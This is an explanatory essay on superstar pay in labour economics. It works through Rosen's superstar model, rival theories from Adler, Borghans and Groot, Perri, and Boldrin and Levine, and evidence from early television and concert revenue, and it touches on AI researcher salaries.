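# Superstar pay: does it reflect greater productivity or a bet on uncertain output?

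## What does it mean for top pay to track productivity?

In most occupations, the best-paid people earn somewhat more than the typical worker, but in a few they earn vastly more. These include film acting, professional sport, popular music, running large companies and, more recently, artificial intelligence research. Economists call these labour markets winner-take-all because pay depends heavily on rank, so someone slightly better than the next person earns far more. Labour economists have long asked why anyone would pay this way. One explanation is that high pay reflects ability that is already visible, and another is that it is a bet on future work whose value is uncertain.

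The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularized the term with a book in 1995. Their short encyclopedia entry under the same title, *Winner-Take-All Society*, contrasts such markets with piece-rate work, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 percent more than one who assembles 100. Similarly, a fruit picker who fills half as many boxes earns half as much, no matter who filled the most. Rank mattered more in the 100-metre final at the 2012 London Olympics, an example in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Usain Bolt won by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1 percent of the race, and most people can't name the silver medallist.

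In a winner-take-all market, pay is convex in talent, rising faster and faster as talent rises. How convex it must be to count as winner-take-all is a matter of judgement, as Darden School of Business' *When winners take all* (2014) points out. The same essay quotes John Kenneth Galbraith's review of Frank and Cook's 1995 book. Galbraith thought they had stretched a good point too far, since no dentist, wheat grower or housepainter dominates the trade. His objection concerns how common these markets are, and it looks fair, because the United States has about 2.2 million jobs for heavy-truck drivers and fewer than 70,000 for actors.

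### How far pay spreads in different occupations

A simple way to compare occupations is to divide 90th-percentile pay, which only the top tenth of workers exceed, by median pay, which half exceed. In Epoch AI's chart of official US data, this ratio is about 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers. The table below shows the ratio calculated from three US Bureau of Labor Statistics wage pages: *Actors*, *Musicians and Singers*, and *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*.

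| Occupation | Date of figures | Median pay | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | May 2025 | $29.05 an hour | $143.68 an hour | 4.9 |
| Musicians and singers | May 2023 | $39.14 an hour | $102.98 an hour | 2.6 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | May 2024 | $57,440 a year | $78,800 a year | 1.4 |

The truck drivers' figure makes sense because employers usually pay them by the mile, plus bonuses, and federal rules allow at most 11 hours of driving between rest periods. Even a brilliant driver moves only one load at a time, while a film actor's output has no such limit.

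The ratios probably understate the pay gap among entertainers. The top tenth of actors includes several thousand people, most of whom are not stars. The wage survey also leaves out the self-employed, who hold 23 percent of actors' jobs, and it excludes royalties, such as the $60–70 million that Epoch AI estimates Taylor Swift earned from Spotify in 2025. Many acting engagements last only a day or a few weeks, so an actor with a high hourly rate can still earn little over the year. Still, none of these flaws looks likely to reverse the ranking of actors above truck drivers, which is what matters here.

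### Talent, output, value and pay

When one person is paid more than another, the gap may reflect differences in their talent, in what they produce, or in what that output is worth to buyers. People arguing about top pay often switch from one of these to another without noticing. A hypothetical example helps separate them.

Ana and Ben plan delivery routes, and Ana is slightly more talented. Talent here means a person's lasting ability in an activity, not what they happen to produce or earn. With the same trucks and customers, her routes burn 99 litres of fuel and his burn 100.

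Saying that one person is even "slightly more" talented than another requires a yardstick, because talent has no natural unit. *Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Autor 2026), quotes the economist Marko Terviö, who points out that one can stretch or squeeze the scale of ability without changing anything of substance, as long as one adjusts the formula for production to match. A sensible yardstick is what each person would produce, on average, in the same job with the same tools. By that measure, Ana leads Ben by 1 percent.

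Their output can differ by much more than that. If the company gives Ana a fleet ten times the size of Ben's, she will route ten times as many parcels. Luck also makes people's results differ, sometimes enormously. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by a careers-advice organisation, gives the lottery as the extreme case, because a few tickets take nearly all the money though every ticket had the same chance. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. Output in many regular jobs is spread far more evenly, with the top tenth of workers producing only about a quarter of it. But where results are heavy-tailed, the distribution alone cannot show that the people at the top were any better than the rest.

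The same planner is worth more to a firm that spends more on fuel. Ana's 1 percent saving is worth $10,000 a year to a firm with a $1 million annual fuel bill and $10 million a year to one with a $1 billion bill.

Two features of the work let the value grow like this. One is joint consumption, which means that one performance or piece of work can serve many users at little extra cost. Ana's method serves ten thousand trucks almost as cheaply as ten, and a printed story reaches readers no village storyteller could have. The other is imperfect substitution, which means that more work of lower quality does not make up for higher quality. A second Ben would not recover the missing 1 percent. Frank and Cook imagine an economist who asks why a firm doesn't save money by hiring two mediocre people in place of an expensive good one. That may work for routine tasks, but two average surgeons or quarterbacks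 are a poor replacement for one gifted one.

Ana's pay depends on how much firms compete for her, as well as on the value she adds. Suppose Ben and many planners just like him earn $80,000 each. If there is only one giant firm and the rest are small, the giant can hire Ana for a little more than the small firms would offer, perhaps $95,000, and keep nearly all of the $10 million. If two equal giants want her, they will bid her pay up to nearly $10.08 million. She would then earn more than a hundred times what Ben does, with a 1 percent difference in talent. Most of her pay would be economic rent, meaning pay above what a person could earn in their next-best occupation.

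The size of the market served magnifies small differences in talent into large differences in pay. Sherwin Rosen, who set out the theory in 1981, named this the superstar effect.

Whether Ana's pay is in line with her productivity depends on what productivity means. Her pay looks absurd relative to her talent but is about right relative to her marginal product. A person's marginal product is the output that would be lost if they left and everyone else rearranged themselves. Suppose a film earns $100 million with its star. Without her, the studio hires the next-best actor and the film earns $95 million. That actor drops out of a smaller film, which hires someone who was out of work and earns $2 million less. The star's marginal product is therefore $7 million, which is more than the $5 million her own studio would lose but far less than the $100 million that defenders of high pay sometimes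 imply.

Economists analyze such reshuffles with an assignment model, which matches people of different talent to firms or audiences of different size and determines pay from the matching. Autor introduces these models by asking whether the enormous skew in earnings reflects a skewed distribution of ability "or something else". In Ana's case, it is mostly something else, but she is not overpaid.

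### Not knowing the person, and not knowing the result

So far everyone has known how good Ana is and what she will save. Employers seldom know this much. Suppose a company hires three engineers, each for one year and one project.

Carla reliably produces work worth $5 million. Dan has a long record, and everyone agrees that one in ten of his projects succeeds and is worth $50 million, while the rest are worth nothing. Eve is new. Half of the people with her background never succeed, the other half succeed one time in five, and nobody can tell which half she is in.

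When hiring, the company can judge a person's expected output, which is the average of what they might produce, weighted by probability. Dan's expected output is one tenth of $50 million, or $5 million. Eve has an even chance of being someone who succeeds one time in five, so her overall chance is also one in ten and her expected output is also $5 million. A risk-neutral employer, one who cares only about the average, will pay up to $5 million for any of the three. Uncertainty alone does not raise Dan's or Eve's pay, and a risk-averse employer would pay them less than Carla.

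After the first year, Dan's expected output is still $5 million whether or not his project succeeded, because the company already knew his odds and one more result hardly changes them. If Eve succeeds, the company learns that she belongs to the good half, and her expected output doubles to $10 million. If she fails, the chance that she belongs to that half falls from one half to four ninths, and her expected output drops to about $4.4 million. This is why economists distinguish talent from demonstrated output, which is what a person has already produced and others can observe. The company learns more about talent from Eve's demonstrated output than from Dan's latest result, which adds almost nothing to what it already knew.

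The distinction also matters for theory. Autor notes that models like Rosen's assume the market knows who is talented, while Terviö later studied how the market discovers talent.

Now suppose the company hires a hundred people like Dan at $5 million each. It spends $500 million and gets, on average, ten successes worth $500 million in total. In that case, ninety people produce nothing and ten produce ten times their pay. The company pays each person exactly their expected output, but pay has no relation to actual results, because everyone earns the same.

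A salary can therefore be both a bet and a fair price for expected productivity, which makes "productivity or uncertainty" a poor way to divide the possibilities. If an employer offers one researcher twenty times what it offers another, the useful questions are whether it has good grounds to expect twenty times the value, and whether the uncertainty itself is worth something beyond that expected value.

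Employers sometimes pay more than a worker's expected output. Edward Lazear's *Hiring Risky Workers* starts from the observation that firms can keep good recruits and dismiss bad ones, which gives a risky recruit extra worth, called option value. Employers can also overpay by mistake. When several bid for the same person and each has to guess at that person's worth, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most, a problem known as the winner's curse.

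Some trades leave more room for such bets than others, and people disagree about which. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* argues that firms in sport and entertainment can calculate their likely return with some accuracy. A club, for instance, can work out what a player will add to ticket sales and sponsorship. Autor, by contrast, cites the economist Richard Caves's remark that "nobody knows" in the creative industries: talent cannot be evaluated until it is put to use. Both views may be right, but about different people. A studio can judge an established star by past work, but when it casts a newcomer it is in the same position as Eve's employer.

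### The two explanations

In Rosen's account, buyers can see who is slightly better. That slight edge is worth a great deal because one person's work can serve a very large market and several less talented people cannot replace the best one. Competition passes much of this value on to the person with the edge. Top pay then reflects a real difference in marginal product, even where the difference in talent is tiny.

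In the rival account, the employer does not yet know how much a hire will produce, either because the person's talent is still uncertain or because the work is unlikely to succeed. The employer pays for expected output, perhaps with a premium for the chance of keeping a rare success, so a salary that was reasonable at hiring can look like a mistake a year later. AI laboratories, whose best-paid researchers earn more than ten times what most of their colleagues do, could be paying for either reason or both.

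## How can a small difference in talent produce a large difference in pay?

Ana's 1 percent edge was worth millions because her employer happened to have an enormous fuel bill. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper, *The Economics of Superstars*, explains how the most talented people come to serve the largest markets. In his model, buyers choose whom to buy from, sellers choose how many buyers to serve, and those choices produce the gap in pay.

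### What buyers will pay for quality

Rosen assumes that buyers care about quality multiplied by quantity. Someone who goes to n concerts by a singer of quality z gets n × z units of enjoyment. If nothing else mattered, two concerts at quality 50 would be as good as one at quality 100. But each concert also requires something from the listener besides the ticket price, mostly time. This fixed cost, s, is the same however good the singer is.

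A listener who pays p for a ticket therefore gives up p + s in return for z units of quality, and looks for the lowest cost per unit, (p + s)/z. A singer who asks for more than the going rate sells no tickets, so competition pushes every singer with an audience to the same cost per unit. If v stands for that common cost, the ticket price is

p = vz − s

Suppose an evening out costs a listener $30 in time and travel, and each unit of quality is worth $1 to them (v = $1). A singer of quality 100 can then charge $70, one of quality 50 can charge $20, and one of quality 30 can't charge anything. Doubling quality from 50 to 100 multiplies the price by 3.5.

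The fixed cost makes singers imperfect substitutes in the model, because anyone who makes up for a weaker singer by going twice has to spend the $30 twice. With the numbers above, a singer of quality 110 charges $80, 14 percent more than the singer of quality 100. Rosen's example was that most people would pay more than 10 percent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 percent more lives than other surgeons. In *Superstars*, a handbook entry on the arts, Schulze calls multiplying quality by quantity a "convenient modelling trick" and adds that Rosen assumed, without explaining why, that people prefer one superb performance to several lesser ones.

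Each extra unit of quality still adds $1 to the ticket price, however high the quality already is. For pay to rise faster and faster with quality, the audience has to grow too.

The price line is straight only if all buyers have the same fixed cost. Rosen argued that if some buyers' time is worth more, they will go to the best singers to get their enjoyment in as few evenings as possible, and the line will bend upward. Champarnaud (2011) disputes this in *Prices for superstars can flatten out*. In Champarnaud's examples, the best artists sell to connoisseurs, who need less time to judge a work, and prices level off near the top. Picasso, Dalí and Miró, for instance, sold large numbers of engravings to connoisseurs at rather low prices for artists of their reputation.

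The objection doesn't seem to work within Rosen's assumptions. For example, a buyer with a fixed cost of $10 might face prices of $5, $20 and $28 for qualities 2, 3 and 4, which level off as quality rises. Including the fixed cost, each unit of quality costs $7.50, $10 and $9.50 respectively. Under Champarnaud's rule for matching buyers to artists, the buyer chooses the point where one more unit of quality costs as much as the average unit, which is around quality 3, the worst deal of the three. The cheap engravings probably need another explanation.

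### How many buyers to serve

A seller decides how large a market to serve. If m is the number of buyers and C(m) is the cost of serving them, the seller earns

(vz − s) × m − C(m)

The quality z that buyers receive depends on the seller's talent, q, and sometimes on m, because a crowd can spoil the experience.

If crowding is no problem, z equals q, and one more unit of talent adds v to the price of every ticket. Someone with 100 customers gains 100 × v, and someone with 10,000 gains 10,000 × v. More talented people also choose to serve more customers, since each customer pays them more. Each additional unit of talent therefore raises pay by more than the last, so pay is convex in talent. How convex it is depends on what limits the seller's growth, and Rosen considered three possibilities.

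**Rising costs.** A dentist can see more patients by working evenings and then weekends, but each added hour is more tiring and the lost leisure matters more. Suppose the dentist needs at least $100 to make the effort of treating the hundredth patient of the month worthwhile, $200 for the two-hundredth, and so on. With v still at $1 and the patients' fixed cost set aside for now, a dentist of quality 100 charges $100 and stops at 100 patients, because the next one would pay too little to justify the effort. Revenue is $10,000, and $5,000 remains after subtracting the cost of effort. A dentist of quality 200 charges $200, stops at 200 patients, takes in $40,000 and has $20,000 left after the same subtraction. The second dentist is twice as talented but earns four times as much, because the price and the number of patients both double.

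Now suppose each visit takes $50 worth of the patient's time. The dentists can charge only $50 and $150, and they see 50 and 150 patients. Their revenues are $2,500 and $22,500, so the better dentist now earns nine times as much. Pay was already convex without imperfect substitution, but imperfect substitution makes the curve steeper.

In both versions, a small difference in talent produces only a small difference in pay. A dentist who is 1 percent better than the first dentist earns about 2 percent more if patients have no fixed cost, and about 4 percent more if they have one.

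A concert costs little more to give to 2,000 people than to 1,000, but the people at the back hear less. The quality each listener gets can be modelled simply as the performer's talent divided by m^b, where m is the audience size and b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much crowding reduces quality. Say b is one third, the listener's fixed cost is $20, v is $1, and putting on the show costs nothing. A performer of talent 300 then earns the most with an audience of 1,000. Each listener gets a quality of 300 ÷ 10 = 30, the ticket costs $30 − $20 = $10, and the performer takes in $10,000. Filling a hall of 1,728 would cut the quality to 25, the ticket price to $5 and the takings to $8,640.

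A performer of talent 600 does best with 8,000 listeners, who also get quality 30 and pay $10 each. This performer earns $80,000, eight times as much as one with half the talent. In general, earnings are proportional to q^(1/b), where q is talent, so when b is one quarter, a performer with twice the talent earns sixteen times as much.

The ticket prices are identical because of this particular formula, in which the better performer keeps admitting people until their show is no better to attend than the other performer's. More often, according to Schulze, better artists have both higher prices and bigger audiences.

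A 1 percent edge in talent still adds only about 3 percent to earnings when b is one third. If b falls to one hundredth, the same edge makes earnings 2.7 times as large. So a small difference in talent produces a large difference in pay only when there is almost no crowding, and recording and broadcasting come close to that.

A recording sounds the same however many people hear it, and another copy costs almost nothing. Since neither crowding nor rising costs limit her audience, the best singer can serve everyone. The price she can charge depends on who could replace her.

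Suppose her quality is 101, the next-best singer's is 100, and listening to an album takes $10 worth of time. The rival would rather sell something than nothing and can cut the price to zero. Listeners would then pay $10, all of it in time, for 100 units of quality, which makes v equal to 10 cents. The star has to match that rate, so she can charge 10 cents for her one extra unit. With 50 million listeners, she earns $5 million and the rival earns nothing. Her rent is

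N × v × (talent gap)

where N is the number of buyers.

In this case she needs both ingredients. Joint consumption gives her 50 million buyers, and imperfect substitution lets her charge them. If listening took no time, people could make up for the rival's slightly lower quality by playing more of the rival's free music, and her 10 cents would fall to zero.

### Why a large market is not enough

In that formula, the star's rent depends on the quality gap as well as on N. If the rival's quality is also 101, the gap is zero and so is the rent, whether the star has 50 million listeners or 5 billion. Even if she were the only singer anyone listened to, she would earn no more than she could in another job.

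Market growth can even reduce the star's income if it attracts better rivals. Suppose the number of listeners rises from 50 million to 500 million, but a new rival has quality 100.99. The star can now charge only about a tenth of a cent per listener, and her income falls from $5 million to roughly $500,000.

In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) considers several artists who share the top level of talent. One of them will serve the whole market, because a recording costs the same to make however many copies it sells. But competition to be that artist pushes the price down to average cost, so she earns only what the poorest of her competitors could make outside the arts.

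An artist far ahead of everyone else, however, is a monopolist, and she may do better by charging a few people a high price than by charging everybody a low one. Adler concludes that a star who is both extremely popular and extremely rich must be ahead "just by the right amount". That may be too strict, since a monopolist who sells to half the market at a high price is still rich. The argument about equal rivals is harder to rebut, and it led Adler to a competing theory in which stars need no extra talent.

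### The objection from Borghans and Groot

Borghans and Groot (1998), in *Superstardom and Monopolistic Power*, argue that talent differences and cheap copying can't produce superstar incomes by themselves. Adler retells their proof with two artists and two consumers. Each consumer would pay up to $1 for artist A's work and up to $2 for artist B's, and making art costs nothing.

Without copying, each artist can serve one person. A charges $1 and B charges $2, and at those prices the consumers are equally happy with either. Then copying becomes free. If B charged both consumers $1.50, each would be 50 cents better off than if they bought nothing. But A could charge 25 cents, which would leave each of them 75 cents better off, and take both customers. B can charge at most $1 without losing them. At that price, B has the entire market and earns 2 × $1 = $2, the same as before.

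This example applies Rosen's formula with small numbers, so it doesn't refute him. There are two buyers, and the gap between the artists is worth $1 to each of them, so B's rent is $2. With 2 million buyers, it would be $2 million. Copying leaves B no richer in the example only because there are as many artists as consumers.

*Supersterren en superinkomens* (Borghans and Groot, 2003), a later article in Dutch, describes the same effect with more people. Borghans and Groot imagine equal numbers of private tutors and pupils, with the tutors evenly spaced in quality. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the tutors' lessons are worth $1, $2, and so on up to $100. Teaching in person, the best tutor earns $100. If she puts her lessons on video, each of the 100 pupils would be willing to pay $100 for it, or $10,000 in total.

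Without the best tutor, the second-best would have made the video, and it would have been worth $99 to each pupil. The best tutor therefore adds $1 for each of 100 pupils, so her marginal product is $100, the same as when she taught one pupil in a room. If rivals can sell videos too and pupils weigh price against quality, $100 is also the most she can earn, and it comes as $1 from each of 100 pupils instead of one high fee from a single pupil.

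The difference in pay depends on how close the best tutors are in talent. In this example, a market with 100 times as many pupils also has 100 times as many tutors, so the gap between the best two shrinks as fast as the audience grows. If the same hundred tutors could reach a million pupils, the $1 gap would be worth $1 million. Whether real markets resemble the first case or the second depends on how many people are nearly as good as the best, which neither Rosen nor Borghans and Groot could settle by argument.

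Borghans and Groot think that real superstars earn far more than their marginal product. They argue that in sport and entertainment, people insist on seeing the best, so they won't switch to a cheaper rival. Even if an amateur offered to run the 100 metres for almost nothing, no one would buy a ticket. Only one person can be the best at a time, and that person has a temporary monopoly. In the tutoring example, the winner would then collect close to $10,000 for a contribution worth $100.

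Adler finds this contradictory, because if a discount already makes up for the lower quality, no one has a reason to hold out for the best. The objection is fair for music, where listeners can still enjoy a slightly worse recording. It is less convincing for a race, where coming first is much of what the audience pays to see, so a runner who finishes second can't offer the same thing at a discount.

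### Does the effect need both ingredients?

Rosen's explanation is usually presented as combining joint consumption with imperfect substitution. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't need imperfect substitution. Total earnings are convex in talent because more talented people sell more, which would happen even if buyers treated two low-quality units as equal to one high-quality unit. The dentists with no fixed cost are an example.

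The earlier *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) models a whole market this way, also without joint consumption. Any number of ordinary performers can enter, every performer's costs rise with output, and a performer who is five times as good can charge exactly five times as much. In one numerical example, 75 ordinary performers each sell half a unit at $1, while five stars who are five times as good each sell two and a half units at $5. The stars are about 6 percent of the performers and sell 25 percent of the output, but receive 62.5 percent of the revenue.

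A star in this market earns 25 times as much as an ordinary performer, but the star is also much better. Someone only 1 percent better than the ordinary performers would earn about 2 percent more. Perri considers this less of a drawback than it seems, because the usual model also has trouble with small gaps in quality. Citing Adler, he points out that a star with a close rival may make nearly all the sales but no significant profit.

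So what does imperfect substitution explain? Perri's answer is the rate of pay, meaning the wage for one unit of work. Top surgeons and lawyers serve one client at a time, so they can't grow rich by selling copies, and yet they charge much more than their colleagues. Suppose a top lawyer succeeds 90 percent of the time and an ordinary one 80 percent, and clients can hire a team that wins if any member succeeds. The number of ordinary lawyers needed to match the star is

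n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.8) ≈ 1.43

A star who is worth 1.43 ordinary lawyers earns 43 percent more, although the star's success rate is only 12.5 percent higher. If the ordinary lawyer instead succeeds 60 percent of the time, the star earns about two and a half times as much.

The calculation assumes that each lawyer has an independent chance at solving the same problem. This is plausible when several people can search for an argument that wins the case. It fits surgery, Rosen's example, poorly because a patient who dies during an operation can't try another surgeon. A team of surgeons is therefore worth less than the formula implies, and the premium for the best surgeon could be higher.

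Boldrin and Levine, in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, keep the assumption that copying is cheap and drop market power instead. Their model has two groups of producers, one slightly better than the other, and each consumer wants one copy from either group. Each group can make a limited number of copies, and the limit rises as technology improves. The table shows the results for 1,000 consumers when the better group can charge 1 percent more.

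| Copies each group can make | Better group sells | Other group sells | Ratio of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 1.01 |
| 600 | 600 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 900 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 990 | 10 | 100 |

As long as the more talented and less talented groups together can't supply everyone, both sell all they make, and better copying helps them equally. Once they can supply everyone, consumers buy from the more talented group first, and the less talented group gets only the remaining demand. The ratio of the more talented group's earnings to the other group's then rises sharply, even though talent hasn't changed and no one has a monopoly.

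The ratio makes the winners look richer than they are. When the better group's sales rise from 500 to 990 copies, its income almost doubles. The ratio grows a hundredfold because the other group loses 98 percent of its sales, and it leaves out whatever those people earn after moving to other work.

The price is a bigger problem. Beyond 500 copies, the weaker producers have capacity to spare, and in a competitive market they ought to undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs. Boldrin and Levine instead keep the price at what the least eager buyer would pay. If the producers did undercut each other, the better group could keep only a premium for its slightly higher quality, much like Rosen's result for free copying.

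These models also lead to different predictions about how file sharing affects stars. Drawing on Boldrin and Levine's work, Clement (2002) suggests in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the technology championed by Napster could create more superstars and widen the gaps in pay. Borghans and Groot expected free copying of music over the internet to bring pop stars' incomes back down to what they contribute. In Rosen's terms, a star who can copy her work cheaply has more buyers to sell to, but if listeners can copy it for free, she may be unable to charge her larger audience.

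### What everyone is supposed to know

The singer earned $5 million because 50 million people could tell quality 101 from quality 100 and each paid 10 cents for the difference. Schulze notes that the lead can be small but has to be perceptible. Listeners who can't hear it have no reason to pay for it. This requirement is in tension with one of the observations that prompted Rosen's paper, that most consumers would struggle to detect more than minor differences between the top performers and those just below them.

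Rosen avoids the difficulty by assuming that everyone can observe talent at no cost. He also leaves uncertainty aside, so no buyer in the model pays for a performance that could turn out badly.

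## Do the highest earners in entertainment and sport have more talent, or larger audiences?

In Rosen's model, pay depends on both talent and audience size. In real markets, more talented performers usually have larger audiences, so economists can't tell from a list of top earners which matters more. They need cases in which one changes while the other stays the same. The arrival of television was one such case, because it gave American entertainers far larger audiences without making them more talented.

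### Television and top pay

*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) used the spread of local television stations to test Rosen's theory. Before television, a successful entertainer typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. The early stations of the 1940s reached many more, but they had to film most shows live near their own antennas because they had no good way to record programmes or relay them over long distances. Cities with a station therefore had their own television stars, while entertainers elsewhere still depended on theatres and clubs.

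The Federal Communications Commission, which issued station licences, ranked cities by fixed characteristics such as population. If it had favoured cities where show business was already booming, top pay would have risen there even without the stations. In 1948 the commission found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years, so several cities that were next in line missed out for a reason unrelated to their entertainers.

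In the 2021 version of the study, Koenig uses census data from 1940 to 1970 to follow actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets. He uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in pay in places that got a television station and subtracts the change over the same years in places that didn't. The result is the effect of the station, provided that pay in both groups of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

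A local television station raised the share of local entertainers who were among the top 1 percent of all American earners from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Entertainment jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, and badly paid ones became more common. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent wherever people could receive a television signal.

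The lost jobs fit Rosen's theory, in which stars gain customers at the expense of other performers. Evidence from county fairs also fits. In an earlier working paper, Koenig (2019) found that receipts from grandstand shows at the fairs fell by about 6 percent when television reached an area, while sales of candy and rides, which television couldn't replace, held steady.

Three checks suggest that television, not a local boom, caused the changes. Top pay did not jump in the cities where the licence freeze had blocked a station. Doctors, engineers and managers in the cities with stations saw no jump either. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved to a few national centres, the advantage of the cities with early stations disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist, had been a favourite on a Los Angeles station, but his attempt at national fame failed, and by the 1960s he was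 reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

Top pay rose much less than audiences did. In the online appendix to the published article, Koenig estimates that a television station raised the 99th percentile of entertainers' pay by about 20 percent, with a plausible range from 5 to 35 percent. The census recorded high wages only up to a ceiling, and estimating the wages above it brings the figure closer to 30 percent. The potential audience of a city's largest show more than quadrupled, according to the working paper.

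The working paper uses these audiences to calculate the elasticity of top pay to audience size, the percentage by which pay rises when the audience grows by 1 percent. The elasticity is 0.17, or 0.15 after adjusting for differences between places. Autor still teaches these figures. They imply that doubling the audience raises top pay by 11 or 12 percent. The working paper gives this increase as 17 percent, but 2 to the power of 0.17 is about 1.12.

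Even the corrected figure is uncertain. In the same working paper, a television station raises top pay by about 15 percent and multiplies audiences by about four and a half, which implies an elasticity nearer 0.09, though the two estimates come from different sets of cities. The audience numbers also count potential viewers, based on theatre seats and on households with a set in range. Neither the 2021 version nor the online appendix of the published article includes the elasticity.

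Whichever number is right, it is far below the elasticity of 1 implied by the simplest version of Rosen's theory, in which a star's rent doubles when her audience doubles. One reason for the gap may be that the 99th percentile in a single city is a well-paid local performer, not a national star. Another is that stations kept much of the gain where they had no local competitor. The share of entertainers in the national top 1 percent barely rose in cities with one station, but rose by about ten percentage points in cities with several, although the second estimate has a wide margin of error. Ana, the route planner, likewise needed a second giant employer to bid her pay up.

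Koenig also checked whether television rewarded a different kind of talent from the theatre. A 1949 yearbook listed the leading television performers, and Koenig found 59 of them in the 1940 census. After adjusting for age, education and sex, about 60 percent were already in the top tenth of earners before television, and fewer than 5 percent were in the bottom tenth. The trade paper *Variety* reported complaints in 1949 that television was poaching stars instead of developing its own.

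So a larger audience raised top pay while the talent available stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence for the market-size part of Rosen's theory, but much weaker evidence about the role of talent. Stations hired performers who were already successful, and viewers may have watched these performers because they were better than the local competition or because they were famous. Either reason would produce the same jump in pay at the top and the same losses below it.

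### The concentration of concert revenue

Television's early stars each worked in one city, whereas popular musicians now perform for the whole world. The economist Alan Krueger measured how concert revenue is divided among them. In *Rockonomics*, Connolly and Krueger (2005) reported that this revenue had become more concentrated among performers. The table combines their figures for 1982 and 2003, which Econlib (2007) quotes, with Krueger's figures for 2017, which The Dangerous Economist (2019) reproduces from a press report.

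| Year | Top 1% of artists | Next 4% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| 2003 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 2017 | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The artists just below the top also fell behind. The next 4 percent together earned more than the top 1 percent in 1982, but less than half as much in 2017. Similarly, in cities with television, the gains shrank quickly below the very highest earners.

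Nearly all of the change had happened by 2003, before the large streaming services existed, so streaming can't explain most of it. Cheap copying of recordings can't be the direct cause either, because these are ticket sales and a stadium has limited seats. Recordings, radio and video may still have helped by making a few acts famous enough to fill stadiums anywhere. Michigan Public (2013) reported that Bruce Springsteen took in more than $199 million from 72 shows in 2012, or about $2.8 million a show.

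The Econlib post raises the possibility that the data leave out small acts. If they do, the true concentration is probably higher, because counting thousands of bar bands would bring more of the big names into the top 1 percent. The post also suggests that ageing bands distort the figures, since ten of the fifteen highest-earning acts of 2002 dated from the baby boomers' teenage years. These bands may have lasted because they were the best of their generation, but they also had an advantage that no new band could match, because millions of people already knew their songs.

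Krueger accepted Rosen's explanation but did not think talent was enough. In his slides, Krueger (2018) lists imperfect substitutes and market size as the causes of superstar earnings, then adds that "luck looms large". In a 2013 speech, he said of the lucky and the talented that "it is often hard to tell the difference". Littlewood (2020), reviewing Krueger's last book, mentions that the Rolling Stones exist only because Mick Jagger and Keith Richards happened to meet on a train. The story shows that chance affects who becomes a star, but not that the two could have done as well without talent.

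### Adler's theory of stars without extra talent

In 1985, Moshe Adler proposed that stars often have no more talent than many artists who remain obscure. He starts from the idea that people have to learn to enjoy art. The more someone knows about a singer, the more they enjoy each song. Economists call this knowledge "consumption capital". People build it up by listening, talking with friends who know the same music, and reading about the singer in the press. Talking and reading are easier when the singer is popular, so people prefer artists others already follow.

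Suppose Mia and Zoe are equally good singers. An album by either gives a listener $10 worth of pleasure, plus 10 cents for each acquaintance who follows the same singer. If a listener has 100 acquaintances and 50 follow each singer, each album is worth $15 to that listener. If by chance 55 choose Mia, her album is worth $15.50 and Zoe's is worth $14.50. The next listener picks Mia, which widens the gap, and some of Zoe's fans switch. Once everyone has switched to Mia, her album is worth $20 to each listener and Zoe's is worth $10.

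Even if Zoe gives her album away, Mia can charge almost $10 and keep her audience, because a listener gains $10 from Zoe's free album. With 50 million listeners, Mia earns nearly $500 million. In Rosen's model, equally talented rivals would wipe out a star's rent. They can't do that here, because Mia's lead is in popularity, which a rival can't copy by singing just as well.

Adler's theory also implies that top pay may not reflect productivity. If Mia retired, her fans would need time to learn Zoe's songs, but eventually they would all follow Zoe and enjoy her music just as much, so almost nothing would be lost in the long run. Mia's pay could therefore exceed her marginal product by hundreds of millions of dollars, even though everyone knows exactly how talented she is and nobody is betting on an uncertain result.

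Artists can promote themselves to gain an early lead instead of relying on chance. Adler mentions authors who buy their own books to get onto the bestseller list, musicians who pay disc jockeys, and appearances on talk shows. Borghans and Groot objected that if many equals compete for one prize, their combined spending on promotion will equal the prize. Adler replies that each would spend little. With a thousand equal candidates and a prize of $10 million, each candidate's chance is worth $10,000, and a winner who spent that much is still rich. This explains how the star can keep a large income, but the thousand candidates together may have spent $10 million to win $10 million, so Borghans and Groot are right that the group as a whole can end up with no net gain.

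Adler's theory also implies that people's opinions are a poor guide to talent. Anyone comparing Mia with Zoe has probably heard much more of Mia and so will think she is better. A fair comparison would need listeners who know both equally well. The theory is hard to test because critics' ratings, awards and sales could all reflect familiarity.

### Tests with singers, songs and pianists

Measuring talent with an instrument avoids relying on people's opinions. In two papers in the 1990s, William Hamlen measured the harmonic content of singers' voices and compared it with their record sales. According to Adler, better voices sold more records, but the differences in voice quality were much larger than the differences in sales. Rosen's theory predicts that sales will differ more than talent does, so Hamlen concluded that the theory did not fit.

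Schulze doubted that harmonic content is the right measure of quality in rock or folk, where a rough voice can suit the song. Adler adds that the songs matter too and may be impossible to measure. If voice quality is only a small part of talent, we would expect a weak link between voice and sales even if talent as a whole fully determined sales. Talent also has no natural unit, so whether voices differ "more" than sales depends on the scale used for voices. Hamlen's safest finding is therefore that voice quality helps to sell records.

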